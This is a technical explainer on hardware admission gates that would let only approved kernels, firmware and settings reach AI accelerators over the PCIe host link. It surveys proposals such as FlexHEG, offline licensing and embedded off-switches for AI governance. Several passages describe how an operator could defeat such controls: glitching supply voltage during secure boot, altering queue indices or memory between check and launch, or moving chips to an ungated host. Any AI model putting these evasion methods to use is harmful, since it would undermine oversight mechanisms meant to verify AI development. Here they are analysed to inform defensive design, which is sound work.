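# Admitting only approved workloads and firmware to AI accelerators at the host link

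## How does a host computer tell an accelerator what to do?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the heavy arithmetic of machine learning. The best-known kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them NVIDIA's, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An ordinary computer, the host, sends the accelerator programs, data and commands over the host link, which is usually PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for expansion cards. The accelerator runs the programs it receives without checking whether anyone has approved them. Some proposals for governing AI chips would put a secure processor on the host link as an admission gate, which would block any program, low-level software or setting that a designated approver had not signed. Nobody is known to have built a complete gate of this kind for data-centre accelerators, and whether one could work depends a good deal on what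 crosses the link and in what form.

### The parts of an AI server

The DGX B300 is a fairly typical machine. NVIDIA lists eight GPUs, each with 288 gigabytes of its own memory, and two Intel Xeon processors with two terabytes of separate memory. The Xeons are the host, which runs the operating system and all the ordinary software. The GPUs exchange data with one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, through two switch chips, so this traffic does not pass through the host. Eight network cards link the machine to the rest of the cluster at 800 gigabits per second each, and connect directly to the GPUs by PCIe. Administrators control the server remotely through a small separate computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC), which stays available even when too few power supplies are working for the server to start.

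These connections differ greatly in speed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a design report on hardware for verifying how developers use AI chips, gives figures for the older H100 GPU: about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe. A device on the host link would therefore have much less traffic to keep up with than one on NVLink, but it would miss everything the accelerators send each other.

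Not every server has this layout. In the GB200 racks that NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes, one host processor and two GPUs share a module that relies on a chip-to-chip connection, NVLink-C2C. The module has no expansion slot between host and GPU for a separate device, so a gate would have to be part of it. The PCIe layout is still current, though. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 6 selected as host CPU for Nvidia DGX Rubin NVL8*, the newer Rubin machine keeps the architecture of the DGX B300, including its Xeon hosts.

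The driver is the host software that turns a program's requests into commands for the accelerator. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, describe two parts of NVIDIA's driver. One is closed source, runs inside the application's process and carries out most of the driver's tasks. The other runs in the kernel, the operating system's privileged core, and handles requests that need kernel privileges, such as mapping memory. NVIDIA published the kernel part's source code in 2022. The closed part writes directly to the GPU for speed, so even an uncompromised operating system does not normally observe individual commands.

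### One matrix multiplication, step by step

In PyTorch, a popular machine-learning framework, the line `c = a @ b` multiplies two matrices. In *What happens when you run a CUDA kernel*, Finn traced a small program through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, from source code to printed result. The program adds two lists of a million numbers, but a matrix multiplication takes the same route.

1. PyTorch, running on the host, passes the operation to a library of ready-made kernels. A kernel, in this sense, is a program that runs on the accelerator. The library picks one that suits the sizes of the matrices, the number format and the model of GPU.

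2. The driver loads the kernel's machine code. Host software can supply a kernel either as a finished binary or, as NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API* explains, as PTX, an intermediate language that the driver translates into machine code for the chip at hand. Finn notes that the driver now puts off loading until the first launch of each kernel. It then copies the code into the GPU's memory, and later launches reuse it.

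3. The driver has the two matrices copied into the GPU's memory, unless they are there already. On the machine that Yan and colleagues studied, a transfer of 24 kibibytes or more took the form of a command with a source address and a destination address, and a copy engine on the GPU fetched the data. Smaller transfers travelled inside the command stream itself, so data and commands do not always take separate paths.

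4. The driver writes a launch command. NVIDIA's *Execution Control* lists what the programmer specifies: the function to run, the number and grouping of its parallel threads, some working memory, and the arguments, which for a multiplication include the locations of the matrices. In Finn's trace these became a 256-byte description that pointed to the machine code but did not contain it. Reading the launch command is thus not enough to identify the kernel. One also has to know what the driver loaded earlier at that place.

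5. The driver notifies the GPU by writing a short value to a register known as the doorbell. The GPU then fetches the new command from its command queue, a list in memory of work to be done, and starts. The host program carries on without waiting.

6. When the kernel finishes, the GPU writes an agreed value to memory as a sign of completion, and a copy engine can send the result back to the host. In a neural network the result more often stays where it is, because the next operation needs it.

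Finn's kernel ran for only about 11 microseconds. Since a large model needs many launches, NVIDIA has worked to reduce the host's work for each one. Yan and colleagues timed the launch of a prepared chain of 2,000 small kernels. The host needed 209 microseconds and several doorbell writes with CUDA 11.8, but only 5.9 microseconds and one doorbell write with CUDA 13.0. A gate that checked work at launch would have to finish within intervals this short, and it could not assume that one doorbell write meant one kernel.

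### Register writes and direct memory access

Two mechanisms carry this traffic. Memory-mapped input/output (MMIO) gives the accelerator's control registers memory addresses, so the host processor writes to a register by writing to its address. The doorbell works this way. Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read or write memory without the host processor copying the data.

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang et al., 2025) describes a prototype security controller that sits on the PCIe connection in front of an accelerator. The researchers tested it with five accelerator models from three makers. According to the paper, data and code usually travel by DMA, while the host uses MMIO to send commands and read status registers. NVIDIA's GPUs, however, also fetch most of their commands by DMA. Both methods use PCIe packets, and each packet has a header with details such as its type, the device that sent the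 request and the address. The controller can therefore filter traffic to very different accelerators, and block some of it, without changes to the chips.

Simple accelerators can work without a command queue. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) uses a matrix-multiplication engine on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure. A complete job consists of 12 register writes totaling 96 bytes. Six give the addresses of the two inputs and the output, three give the matrix sizes, two hold control settings, and the last sets the start bit. The engine accepts each write separately and runs whatever its registers hold when the start bit arrives. Altering the output address is enough to send the result to the wrong place, even if the kernel, or in this case the circuit, is the approved one.

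### Kernels, firmware and configuration

A gate could admit or refuse kernels, but kernels are numerous and change often, and AI model developers write their own.

Firmware is the low-level software that runs on an accelerator's own control processors. It changes far less often than kernels do, and it matters more. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each NVIDIA GPU contains between 10 and 40 such processors. One of them, the GPU System Processor, communicates with the driver and has access to everything in the chip. An approver would gain little from vetting every kernel if the operator, the party that runs the accelerator and its host software, could replace the firmware.

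Configuration commands change how the device behaves without supplying a program. Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing*, give the example of NVIDIA's A100, which the host can divide into several smaller GPUs of adjustable size. They also warn that an attacker who controls the operating system can reconfigure a device, or overwrite its firmware, after the device has started correctly. A gate that dealt with firmware and configuration only at start-up would not prevent this.

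### Hashes, signatures, secure boot and attestation

To recognise approved kernels, the gate could hold an allowlist of their hashes and refuse anything whose hash is not on it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash.

With digital signatures, the gate does not need to hold that list. The approver signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. The signature proves only that the file was approved, so a signed kernel can still be harmful if the approver misjudged it.

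With secure boot, code built into the device checks the firmware's signature at startup and runs the firmware only if the manufacturer has signed it. Many devices also reject older versions, so that nobody can reinstall firmware with a known flaw.

Attestation is a device's signed statement of which firmware and settings it is running. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for facilities that hold valuable AI models, calls for accelerators to sign measurements taken during start-up with hardware-protected keys. Someone elsewhere can then check the statement without trusting the host. But attestation only reports what is running, so if the statement shows the wrong firmware, someone still has to act, for example by withholding data or sending an inspector.

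### Recording and refusing

A monitor records what an accelerator receives or does so that someone can examine the record later, whereas an admission gate can refuse an item before it has any effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and counts enforcement built into hardware among the least mature. This is unsurprising, because a gate has to decide in time on everything it covers, while a monitor can take samples, or fall behind and catch up. A mistake in a gate also stops legitimate work or lets forbidden work through, whereas a mistake in a monitor spoils a record.

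A device in the same position on the path can be either a monitor or a gate. To record NVIDIA's commands, Yan and colleagues modified the open part of the driver so that each doorbell write went first to an ordinary page of memory. The closed part of the driver paused while their code read the waiting commands and then passed the value on to the real doorbell. They used this code only as a monitor, but it could have blocked commands by withholding the value. It would still have been a poor gate against the operator, who can reinstall the original driver.

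Petrie and Aarne make a similar point about trustworthy logs of the software on the host. Such a log can show that a developer ran the agreed program, but the developer could still run a different one on the same chips without logging it.

### The operator as the adversary

An admission gate has to restrain the accelerator's own operator. The operator controls the operating system, the driver and every application, may want to break the rules, and may have physical access to the machine. El-Hadedy's design likewise assumes that all the ordinary software on the processor may be hostile, and may alter, reorder, drop or resend any job on its way to the accelerator.

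Most research on protecting accelerators addresses a different threat. Wang and colleagues and Dhar and colleagues want to protect a cloud customer's data and programs from the company that owns the machines, and they treat the customer's own code as trusted. A gate that enforces rules on AI development has to check that code. The engineering in these papers is still useful evidence about what a device on the link can read and block, but their security arguments only partly apply.

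Physical access is harder to defend against. El-Hadedy leaves physical attacks out of scope, which is reasonable for a research prototype, but the operator of a data centre can open the server. The crudest attack is to move the accelerator to another host with no gate in between. Petrie and Aarne describe a subtler one, in which the attacker disturbs a chip's supply voltage at the exact moment when secure boot checks a signature, so that a device without countermeasures accepts firmware it should have rejected. A company cheating on domestic rules would probably confine the secret to a few trusted employees. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of specialists, and one breaking it openly might use thousands.

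No check on the host link can prevent this by itself. Prevention requires a protective enclosure that either reliably shows that someone has opened it or disables the accelerator in response. Enclosures of the second type exist for small cryptographic processors. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four products on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such devices. An enclosure for an accelerator would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Petrie and Aarne think a capable state could probably defeat even the best existing enclosures. Ansari proposes a more modest goal than an enclosure that nobody can open, which is reliable evidence of tampering of the kind that nuclear inspectors use.

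It is a separate open problem whether such an enclosure can be built at reasonable cost. The discussion of gates below assumes an enclosure around the gate, the accelerator and the wiring between them. The operator can then act on this hardware only through software and the connections that must pass through the enclosure for the machine to work.

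## Who has proposed such a gate, and for what purpose?

The main proposals for governing AI chips each contain part of an admission gate, but none describes one that would check every kernel, firmware image and setting against an approved list. The earliest were written with export controls in mind and would make a chip stop working unless an authority kept renewing its permission to run. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) comes closer because it puts a trusted processor between the accelerator and the outside world. But the version its designers recommend building first would mostly check what the operator declares and would block little.

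### Licences that cover the chip, whatever it runs

In January 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. According to its subtitle, it covers technical solutions that would exempt certain chips from US export controls. The appeal is that a government has less reason to ban a chip's sale if it can limit how the chip is used. Two of the paper's mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set, recur in later proposals.

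Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a short message signed by some authority. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the chip needs no internet connection. Ansari reports that the RAND paper points to counters already present in NVIDIA's H100, which track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and traffic over PCIe and NVLink. With some added logic, a licence could set a maximum for these counters. The chip would run any workload until it reached the maximum, and would then refuse all further work.

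A fixed set limits which accelerators can work together. Petrie and Aarne suggest that encryption could achieve something similar by letting only specific GPUs decrypt the data that a training run sends between them. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, would use fixed sets to prevent unauthorised training of AI models, and offline licensing to enforce limits on who uses a chip and where. A fixed set would prevent a buyer from combining many small purchases into one large cluster, but it would not restrict which programs run within the set.

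Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of copies of the licence check into the accelerator's own circuits. Each copy, called a security block, controls a small but essential function, such as addition or the routing of data within the chip. The block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and raises its stored allowance. Each operation the block allows lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops. Since each licence is valid for only one random number, the owner cannot reuse it. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of an H100, and an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging neighbouring circuits.

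These designs rely on permission that expires rather than on a stop signal, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal.

An off-switch of this kind admits every program until the allowance runs out, then refuses them all. Petrie leaves finer control to future work, in which a licence might permit only specific model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or approved workloads. That would be a large addition, because a security block that routes data cannot determine which program the data belongs to, so another component would first have to identify the program.

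The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for exported AI chips but, as introduced, would not require anyone to approve workloads. Location verification has a narrower purpose. It would let chip owners give evidence that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

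### FlexHEG and its interlock

David "davidad" Dalrymple conceived FlexHEG at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. It is meant for agreements between rival states, each of which might accept limits on AI development if it could be sure the others were keeping to them. There may be no inspector they would all trust with their secrets, so the hardware would take the inspector's place.

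The first public description, a memo titled *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), comes very close to an admission gate. Executable instructions would have to pass through a separate processor on the device before the accelerator could load them. Under the memo's security standard, there should be no technically viable way to bypass this check without leaving the chip permanently unusable, even with sophisticated physical tampering.

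An interim report that followed the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), describes an interlock that stops the accelerator from executing any instruction that the separate processor has not marked as permitted. Its example is a cap on the size of training runs. Each processor counts the computation behind every intermediate result and blocks any operation that would combine several results into a total above the cap. Trusted organisations could hold licences for a higher cap.

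This interlock would apply rules instead of checking a list of approved programs, so an unreviewed kernel could run as long as the total stayed below the cap. The approver would sign the rules and the firmware that applies them. The approver would not have to review a constant stream of new kernels, but the processor would have to determine what each piece of submitted work does, which is far harder than comparing a hash with a list.

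By April 2025 the proposal had grown into three reports, with settled names for its parts. The guarantee processor is auditable and checks the accelerator's use against agreed rules. It sits with the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and Aarne define an interlock as a FlexHEG component on the accelerator's data path. In their main design it is the "only path for data and instructions to enter the accelerator", so it can monitor or control everything that goes in.

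That would cover more than an admission gate on the host link. Accelerators also receive data from one another over NVLink, so an interlock that was the only path would have to keep up with that faster traffic. The advantage is that the interlock could treat the accelerator as a black box, so the guarantee processor would not have to trust the chip's internal workings and the chip's designer would have to share fewer secrets.

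In the interim report, Petrie and colleagues also argue for keeping the guarantee processor on a separate chip, because outsiders can audit a small separate chip more easily than a block buried in a closed-source accelerator. However, someone could divert accelerators from the supply chain before the extra chip is fitted. To prevent this, the manufacturer could pair the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator does not work without the guarantee processor. A gate on the host link would need the same protection.

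In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) sketch a design for states that do not trust each other's chips at all. Everything would pass through two processors built to the same specification, one from each of two rival blocs, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. They suggest that this might raise the overhead from, say, 5% to 10%, but do not discuss the details of the integration.

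### Why the network card is a poor place to check kernels

Petrie and Aarne favour modifying or replacing the network card to add a FlexHEG to existing accelerators. Amazon already fits its own network cards to the NVL72, NVIDIA's rack of 72 GPUs, so the accelerator's maker does not have to supply this part. Modern cards have programmable processors and hardware that can encrypt 800 gigabits per second. The card can also monitor how data moves between servers. A rule about a large training run depends on this information, because each accelerator on its own may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplications.

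This is in tension with the idea of a single path, because whether a network card carries the host's commands depends on the server's layout. In the GB200 modules that make up an NVL72 rack, kernels go straight from the host processor to the GPUs without crossing the network card, so the guarantee processor would have to detect them some other way.

Petrie and Aarne propose that the host or the accelerator declare to the guarantee processor what each operation is going to do. The guarantee processor would then check the claim, for example by reading parts of the accelerator's memory through DMA and recomputing a random sample of the results. They also mention a more direct method, reading the kernels themselves, but this works only if the accelerator can be trusted to follow its instructions and the guarantee processor can reliably monitor which instructions arrive. A network card in a GB200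 rack cannot reliably monitor those instructions.

Declaration with spot checks is a form of audit, so it can detect an undeclared kernel only after the kernel has run. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge weaknesses in the checks. A sophisticated operator might falsify what the network card reads from the accelerator's memory, and NVIDIA's current form of confidential computing (hardware protection that hides a workload from the machine's owner) blocks such reads by outside devices. Their research plan leaves open whether a guarantee processor on the accelerator chip or in its memory would be significantly harder to deceive.

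A network card can still block data from being sent to another server, or leave incoming data encrypted. These controls are effective against the largest training runs, which cannot do without the network. Meta, for example, used 16,000 H100s to train its largest Llama 3 model. The controls have little effect on a job that fits within a single NVL72 rack, where the GPUs can exchange everything over NVLink. The network card is therefore a reasonable place to enforce a fixed set or a cap on cluster size, but a poor place to approve individual kernels.

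### What each position would see

Petrie and Aarne list four places for an interlock: on the accelerator die, on a chiplet (a small separate piece of silicon) beside it, in the accelerator's memory, or in a separate network relay or switch. They also consider a plug-in card and new firmware for processors already in the accelerator. The four places do not include a device that carries only the host link, like the prototype controller that Wang and colleagues built. These positions differ a good deal in how much of the host's submitted work they expose to the interlock.

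| Position | What it sees of the work the host submits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Block on the accelerator die | Potentially all of it, including data the chip has decrypted, if the designer routes commands through the block | Only the chip's designer can add it, and only to new chips |
| Chiplet beside the die | Whatever crosses the connections routed through it | Little space, and any delay slows the accelerator |
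| Device in the host link | All programs, commands and data from the host, unless they are encrypted; nothing sent over NVLink | No slot for it in modules such as the GB200 |
| Plug-in PCIe card beside the path | Only what it can read from the accelerator's memory | It cannot hold anything back, and its readings may be false |
| Network card | Traffic between servers; host commands only if the layout sends them that way or someone declares them | An undeclared kernel can run unseen |
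| Firmware on the chip's own processors | Potentially a great deal, since one of NVIDIA's has access to the whole chip; seeing each launch in time depends on the chip's design | The manufacturer must sign it, and outsiders cannot easily audit it |

The positions that allow the best observation also need the most help from the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. Firmware is quicker to deploy, but its security is limited by the protections the chip already has.

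### Signed workloads that need no licence

The clearest example of an allowlist in these proposals is the baseline ruleset in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025). This is a simple and fairly restrictive set of rules that a device falls back to when its licence or full ruleset expires, and the paper compares it to a bill of rights. It is meant to reduce a political concern that if chips stop whenever their licences lapse, the licensing authority can remotely shut down other people's computers.

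The baseline could permit any computation on a cluster too small to be dangerous. It could also permit a class of irrevocably allowed workloads, which are specific jobs that authorities have signed as safe, such as running a particular AI model with particular safeguards or a commonly used scientific simulation. In a larger cluster, a device without a licence would still run these jobs but refuse unapproved ones.

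Signing most popular models in this way could reverse the normal licensing arrangement. Most chips that serve models to users could run permanently without a licence if they were restricted to signed jobs, and only organisations that wanted to develop new models would apply for one. An approver would then review a limited number of widely used workloads, which seems easier to manage than reviewing everything developers write.

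Petrie and colleagues point out that irrevocable approval is a problem because a model's dangers may become known only long after its release. Nor could anyone reliably force owners to install a corrected baseline, so a loophole in the original might stay open for the life of the chip. And if individual states could sign jobs for themselves, they could undermine an international agreement.

The device also has to recognise that the job it receives is the signed one, with the same weights and with the safeguards switched on, but the report does not explain how it would do this. Recognising only the kernels would not be enough, because a model with its safeguards removed can use the same kernels.

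Licences could also apply to single actions. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device might refuse certain types of training run unless one or more authorities had signed that run. This is full admission control, but they present it as one option among many and do not work out the details.

### Proving past use and preventing future use

How much of this machinery someone needs depends on what they want to guarantee. For example, a developer can prove that its chips did not train a model above some size last year by showing that permitted jobs and idle time add up to the chips' full capacity. This requires a complete record that is hard to falsify, but it doesn't require blocking forbidden jobs.

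A promise about future use is harder to make credible, because the developer may change its mind. According to Petrie and Aarne, an enclosure that shows tampering is enough to prove past use, but prevention requires one that disables the accelerator before an intruder can remove the guarantee processor. A developer that is proving compliance can install new rules when it likes, because its certificate records which rules applied. For prevention, the device has to stop if its owner ignores an update, so each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the device may run.

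A cheaper, intermediate arrangement is for an authority to issue short licences and renew them only after auditors have seen evidence that recent use followed the rules. Petrie and Aarne think that modified firmware and verification software might make this possible on existing chips. It would not stop the first violation, which could continue until the licence ran out. A licence of a week or two might be good enough if the concern is a training run that takes months, but clearly not if it is a single short job.

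FlexHEG devices were originally meant only to prevent violations, enforcing agreed rules entirely by themselves and reporting to nobody. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues conclude that this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because a chip cannot detect whether its user has malicious intent and partly because states may see binding rules inside their own computers as violating their sovereignty. The overview therefore treats enforcement as optional. This weakens the case for a gate, since much of what the designers now hope to achieve would need only a trustworthy monitor. Prevention still has an advantage where punishment would not deter the violator or would come too late.

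### How ready the technology is

The August 2024 memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. A FlexHEG prototype existed by April 2025, but the one Petrie and Aarne mention monitors the accelerator from the outside, by measuring its power use. In April 2026 Ansari still placed on-chip metering of computation, which he takes to include both FlexHEG and Petrie's off-switches, on the third of four levels of readiness. He labels that level "requires R&D" and defines it as technically plausible but without working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop such mechanisms, and that wide deployment would take another four years.

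Ansari also writes that off-switches spread across a chip provide redundancy but have no single protective boundary around them. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect but is a single point of failure. He suggests adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and keeping enclosed guarantee processors for cases that demand more assurance.

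A guarantee processor that sits between the chip and the outside world has to handle all the chip's traffic, and Ansari writes that the published literature has not yet addressed how this would affect performance. That is slightly overstated, because Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate the overhead of encryption. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all PCIe traffic about 0.5%. They guess that developers might typically tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if regulations required it. By that standard, a gate on the host link looks tolerable and a full interlock looks borderline. But these figures cover only encryption, not how long an accelerator would sit idle while a processor in its path checked whether to let a command through.

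## Can a device on the host link read what is being submitted?

A device on the host link can read every packet that crosses it unless confidential computing has encrypted the contents. But the packets that start work mostly contain addresses rather than programs, so a gate must also determine what is in the accelerator's memory at that moment.

### A kernel launch as traffic on the link

According to NVIDIA's manual for its Volta GPUs, the driver submits work in four steps. It writes commands into a command buffer, adds an entry to the command queue that points to this buffer, and advances an index that marks the end of the valid entries. It then writes the queue's number to the doorbell register.

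What crosses the link depends on where these structures are. On the A40 GPU that Yan and colleagues studied, the queue was in the GPU's memory and the command buffer was in the host's. A gate on that machine would see a launch like this:

1. The host writes an 8-byte queue entry into GPU memory. It gives the address and length of one stretch of the command buffer.
2. The host advances the index and writes four bytes to the doorbell.
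3. The GPU reads the queue entry from its own memory, which causes no traffic on the link. It then sends the host a read request for the command buffer.
4. The reply to that request carries the commands. This is the first time they cross the link.
5. The GPU carries out the commands. If one of them is a copy from host memory, the GPU sends more read requests to fetch the data.

A filter that examined only what the host sends unprompted would therefore see a pointer and a doorbell write, but no commands.

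For a kernel launch, the commands lead to a 256-byte launch descriptor, which points to the machine code. Finn explains that the descriptor also fills a small region of constant memory with the kernel's arguments and the number and grouping of its threads.

AMD's format is more compact, because the queue entry is itself the launch descriptor. According to AMD's *ROCm Code Object Format*, software reserves a slot in the queue, fills in the packet, changes the packet's type from "invalid" to "kernel dispatch" in one indivisible operation, and then rings the doorbell. The source code of gem5, a hardware simulator, lists the packet's fields. A gate would need most of these fields, and their NVIDIA equivalents.

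| What the gate needs to know | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Which queue has new work | Number written to the doorbell | The queue's own doorbell signal |
| Where the commands are | Address and length in the queue entry | In the queue entry itself |
| Which program will run | Code address in the launch descriptor | Handle to a code object |
| With which arguments | Constant memory filled from the descriptor | Address of the arguments |
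| How many threads | Launch descriptor | Grid and work-group sizes |
| Where the GPU signals completion | Address and value in a separate command | Completion signal |

### What an address refers to

Yan and colleagues print the decoded commands for a 64-megabyte copy. The copy takes nine 32-bit words, which contain a source address, a destination address, a length, some headers and a final word that starts the transfer. The addresses are 0x7fa820000000 and 0x7fa80e000000. Nothing in the nine words shows which address is in host memory, or whether the copied data is training data or kernel code.

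Both are virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations using page tables. According to NVIDIA's manual on GPU memory structures, each context (the GPU's state for one application) has its own page tables, so the same address can refer to different memory in two contexts. A context can also have up to 64 subcontexts with page tables of their own. With one optional setting, the GPU also looks up addresses in the host processor's page tables, which the operator controls through the operating system. A gate would have to forbid this setting or check every resulting translation.

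Translation is possible. Yan and colleagues took the queue number from the doorbell write, looked up the driver's record of that queue, and used it to locate the newest entry. They translated the entry's address, read the entry, and then did the same for the command buffer. *Ring and IB Decoding* shows that umr, an AMD debugging tool, can also start from a dispatch packet, find the kernel's code in memory and print it as readable instructions. But both methods run on the host and depend on host software that the operator could falsify. A gate would have to build its own records, starting when the accelerator resets and following every context the driver sets up.

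A launch command identifies its program by address, and most launches reuse code that the driver copied in earlier. Suppose the gate hashes the code during that copy and finds the hash on the allowlist. An hour later, a launch command arrives with the same address. If the operator has since overwritten the code there, or changed the page table so that the address maps to different memory, the same command will run a different program. Approving the command therefore doesn't ensure that an approved program runs unless the gate also controls what is at that address.

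Tracking where code goes in GPU memory is hard. When a GPU fetches a kernel by DMA, its read request gives the kernel's location in host memory, and the reply contains the code. The destination in GPU memory appears only in the copy command, so the gate would have to read that command first, translate the destination and match the later replies to it.

There are other ways to write to GPU memory. Small transfers can travel inside the command stream, and a short kernel easily fits into one. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a window that maps GPU memory to a range of PCIe addresses, which lets the host write to it directly. The signal that a job has finished is also a write, because the command specifies an address and a value to store there. An operator could in principle use a long series of such commands to assemble a kernel a few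 bytes at a time, if the page tables allowed writes to that memory.

### Changes between the check and the launch

A gate may read a command correctly and still approve the wrong thing, because the operator can change memory between the check and its use. On Yan and colleagues' machine, the command buffer is in host memory, which the operator can rewrite at any time.

Unlike software that inspects memory, a device on the link can check the reply to the GPU's own read request and pass on exactly the bytes it checked. The operator then can't change a command in the command buffer between the check and its use, as long as the device can hold back the reply until it has seen each command in full. Data that the commands only point to can still change after the check. On AMD's GPUs, for example, a running kernel reads its arguments directly from the memory that the host program filled in. If the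 operator can still write to that memory, they can change an argument after the launch, or even while the kernel is running.

The doorbell is also a poor place to decide whether to admit work. According to NVIDIA, a doorbell write signals only that a queue may have new work. The GPU reads the index later, when that queue's turn comes. An operator could submit one approved entry, ring the doorbell, and then move the index past a second, unapproved entry before the GPU reads the index. The GPU would then run both. NVIDIA also mentions another register with the same effect. Ordinary applications cannot reach it, but an operator who controls the operating-system kernel could. The gate would have to control the index and the queue entries, as well as every register that can start work.

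Yan and colleagues paused the driver at each doorbell write, which was good enough for studying a driver that was not designed to deceive them. A hostile operator could use another processor core or another device to rewrite the memory being inspected during the pause.

### Work that starts inside the accelerator

Yan and colleagues used an NVIDIA feature called CUDA Graphs for the prepared chain of 2,000 kernels that they timed. They found that launching the chain took 45,476 bytes of commands with CUDA 11.8, or about 23 bytes per kernel, and 2,216 bytes with CUDA 13.0, or about 1.1 bytes per kernel. 2,216 bytes is too little to hold an address for each kernel. The driver can upload a reusable description of the graph beforehand, so the launch does not need to repeat it.

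A gate would therefore have to check the graph when the driver uploads it, and protect the description until the launch, just as it protects code. NVIDIA has worked hardest to reduce the launch overhead of graphs, but they are also among the hardest features to read, because NVIDIA has not published what many of the fields in these commands mean. Yan and colleagues could recover the fields' names but chose not to guess their meanings.

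CUDA also allows a running kernel to launch other kernels. These launches start inside the GPU, so nothing about them needs to cross the host link. The gate could refuse any kernel that uses this feature, or approve it only together with everything it might launch. The command stream can have hidden contents too. The *Hardware docs* for Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, include an example of a command that calls a macro, a short program stored in the GPU's front end that can issue further commands. A gate that saw only the call could not identify those commands.

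### Formats that change or have no public description

Some of these formats have lasted a long time. envytools' *DMA submission to FIFOs on NV4*, a reverse-engineered description of NVIDIA hardware, traces the ring of address-and-length pairs back to the G80 generation, launched in 2006. Yan and colleagues write that the sequence of command buffer, queue entry and doorbell stays the same across generations, so their method needs only the definitions for each new model.

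The launch descriptor is less stable. When the open-source driver *nvk* added support for computing on NVIDIA's Ampere generation, it adopted a third version of the descriptor and had to change the launch command. The driver now has code, introduced in *nvk,nak*, to ensure that it sets every field in every version it supports. A gate would need similar code for reading descriptors, and a mistake in it might let a forbidden kernel through.

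The messages between the driver and the GPU's own firmware are even less stable. NVIDIA has moved most of the GPU's initialisation and resource management to the GPU System Processor, so a gate that tracked memory would probably have to understand these messages too. *Merge tag 'topic/nvidia-gsp-2023-11-03'* (Torvalds, 2023), which added support for this firmware to Linux, warns that its interface has no stability between releases. The developers planned to stay on one release for as long as possible. An operator who needs a newer GPU or a security fix may have to change releases, and the gate would then have to be updated to match.

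NVIDIA's *open-gpu-doc* gives only incomplete descriptions of the company's hardware interfaces. Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources* describes what driver developers know as a mix of official and reverse-engineered information, and Gu and colleagues had to fill some gaps with speculation. These gaps are a serious obstacle for an outsider building a gate, but much less of one for NVIDIA, which has the full specifications. A gate for these GPUs therefore realistically needs either the manufacturer's help or a deliberately small set of properly documented commands.

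### What the gate would have to do

The gate would have to track the accelerator's memory, recording for each context where the page tables are, what they contain, and which pages hold approved code. These records would be fairly small. If a GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory uses 64-kilobyte pages, the larger page size in the Volta manual, it has about 4.4 million pages, so marking approved code with one bit per page takes about 550 kilobytes. Detecting every change is harder because some changes happen entirely inside the GPU.

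The gate must therefore also protect the pages that hold code. It can refuse host writes and copy commands aimed at them, but a running kernel writes to GPU memory without any traffic on the host link. An approved kernel given a malicious output address might overwrite another kernel's code. The page tables have to prevent this by marking code as read-only, so the gate has to control the page tables too. One solution is for the driver to request each page-table change and the gate to make it. Before the driver can reuse a code page for data, the gate has to withdraw its approval of any launch that points to that page.

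Commands, descriptors and arguments must stay unchanged from the check until the accelerator has finished with them. A gate can ensure this by copying them into memory that the operator cannot write to, checking the copy, and letting the accelerator fetch work only from that memory.

Software has inspected GPU commands before. In 2014 Tian, Dong and Cowperthwaite of Intel described gVirt, which lets several virtual machines share one Intel graphics processor. Each virtual machine runs the ordinary driver, and gVirt scans the machine's command buffers to prevent it from interfering with the others. Since a malicious virtual machine could change its commands after the scan, gVirt copies the main queue and write-protects the other command buffers. According to Yan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues more recently intercepted NVIDIA's command buffers in the operating-system kernel so that cloud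 customers could share a GPU.

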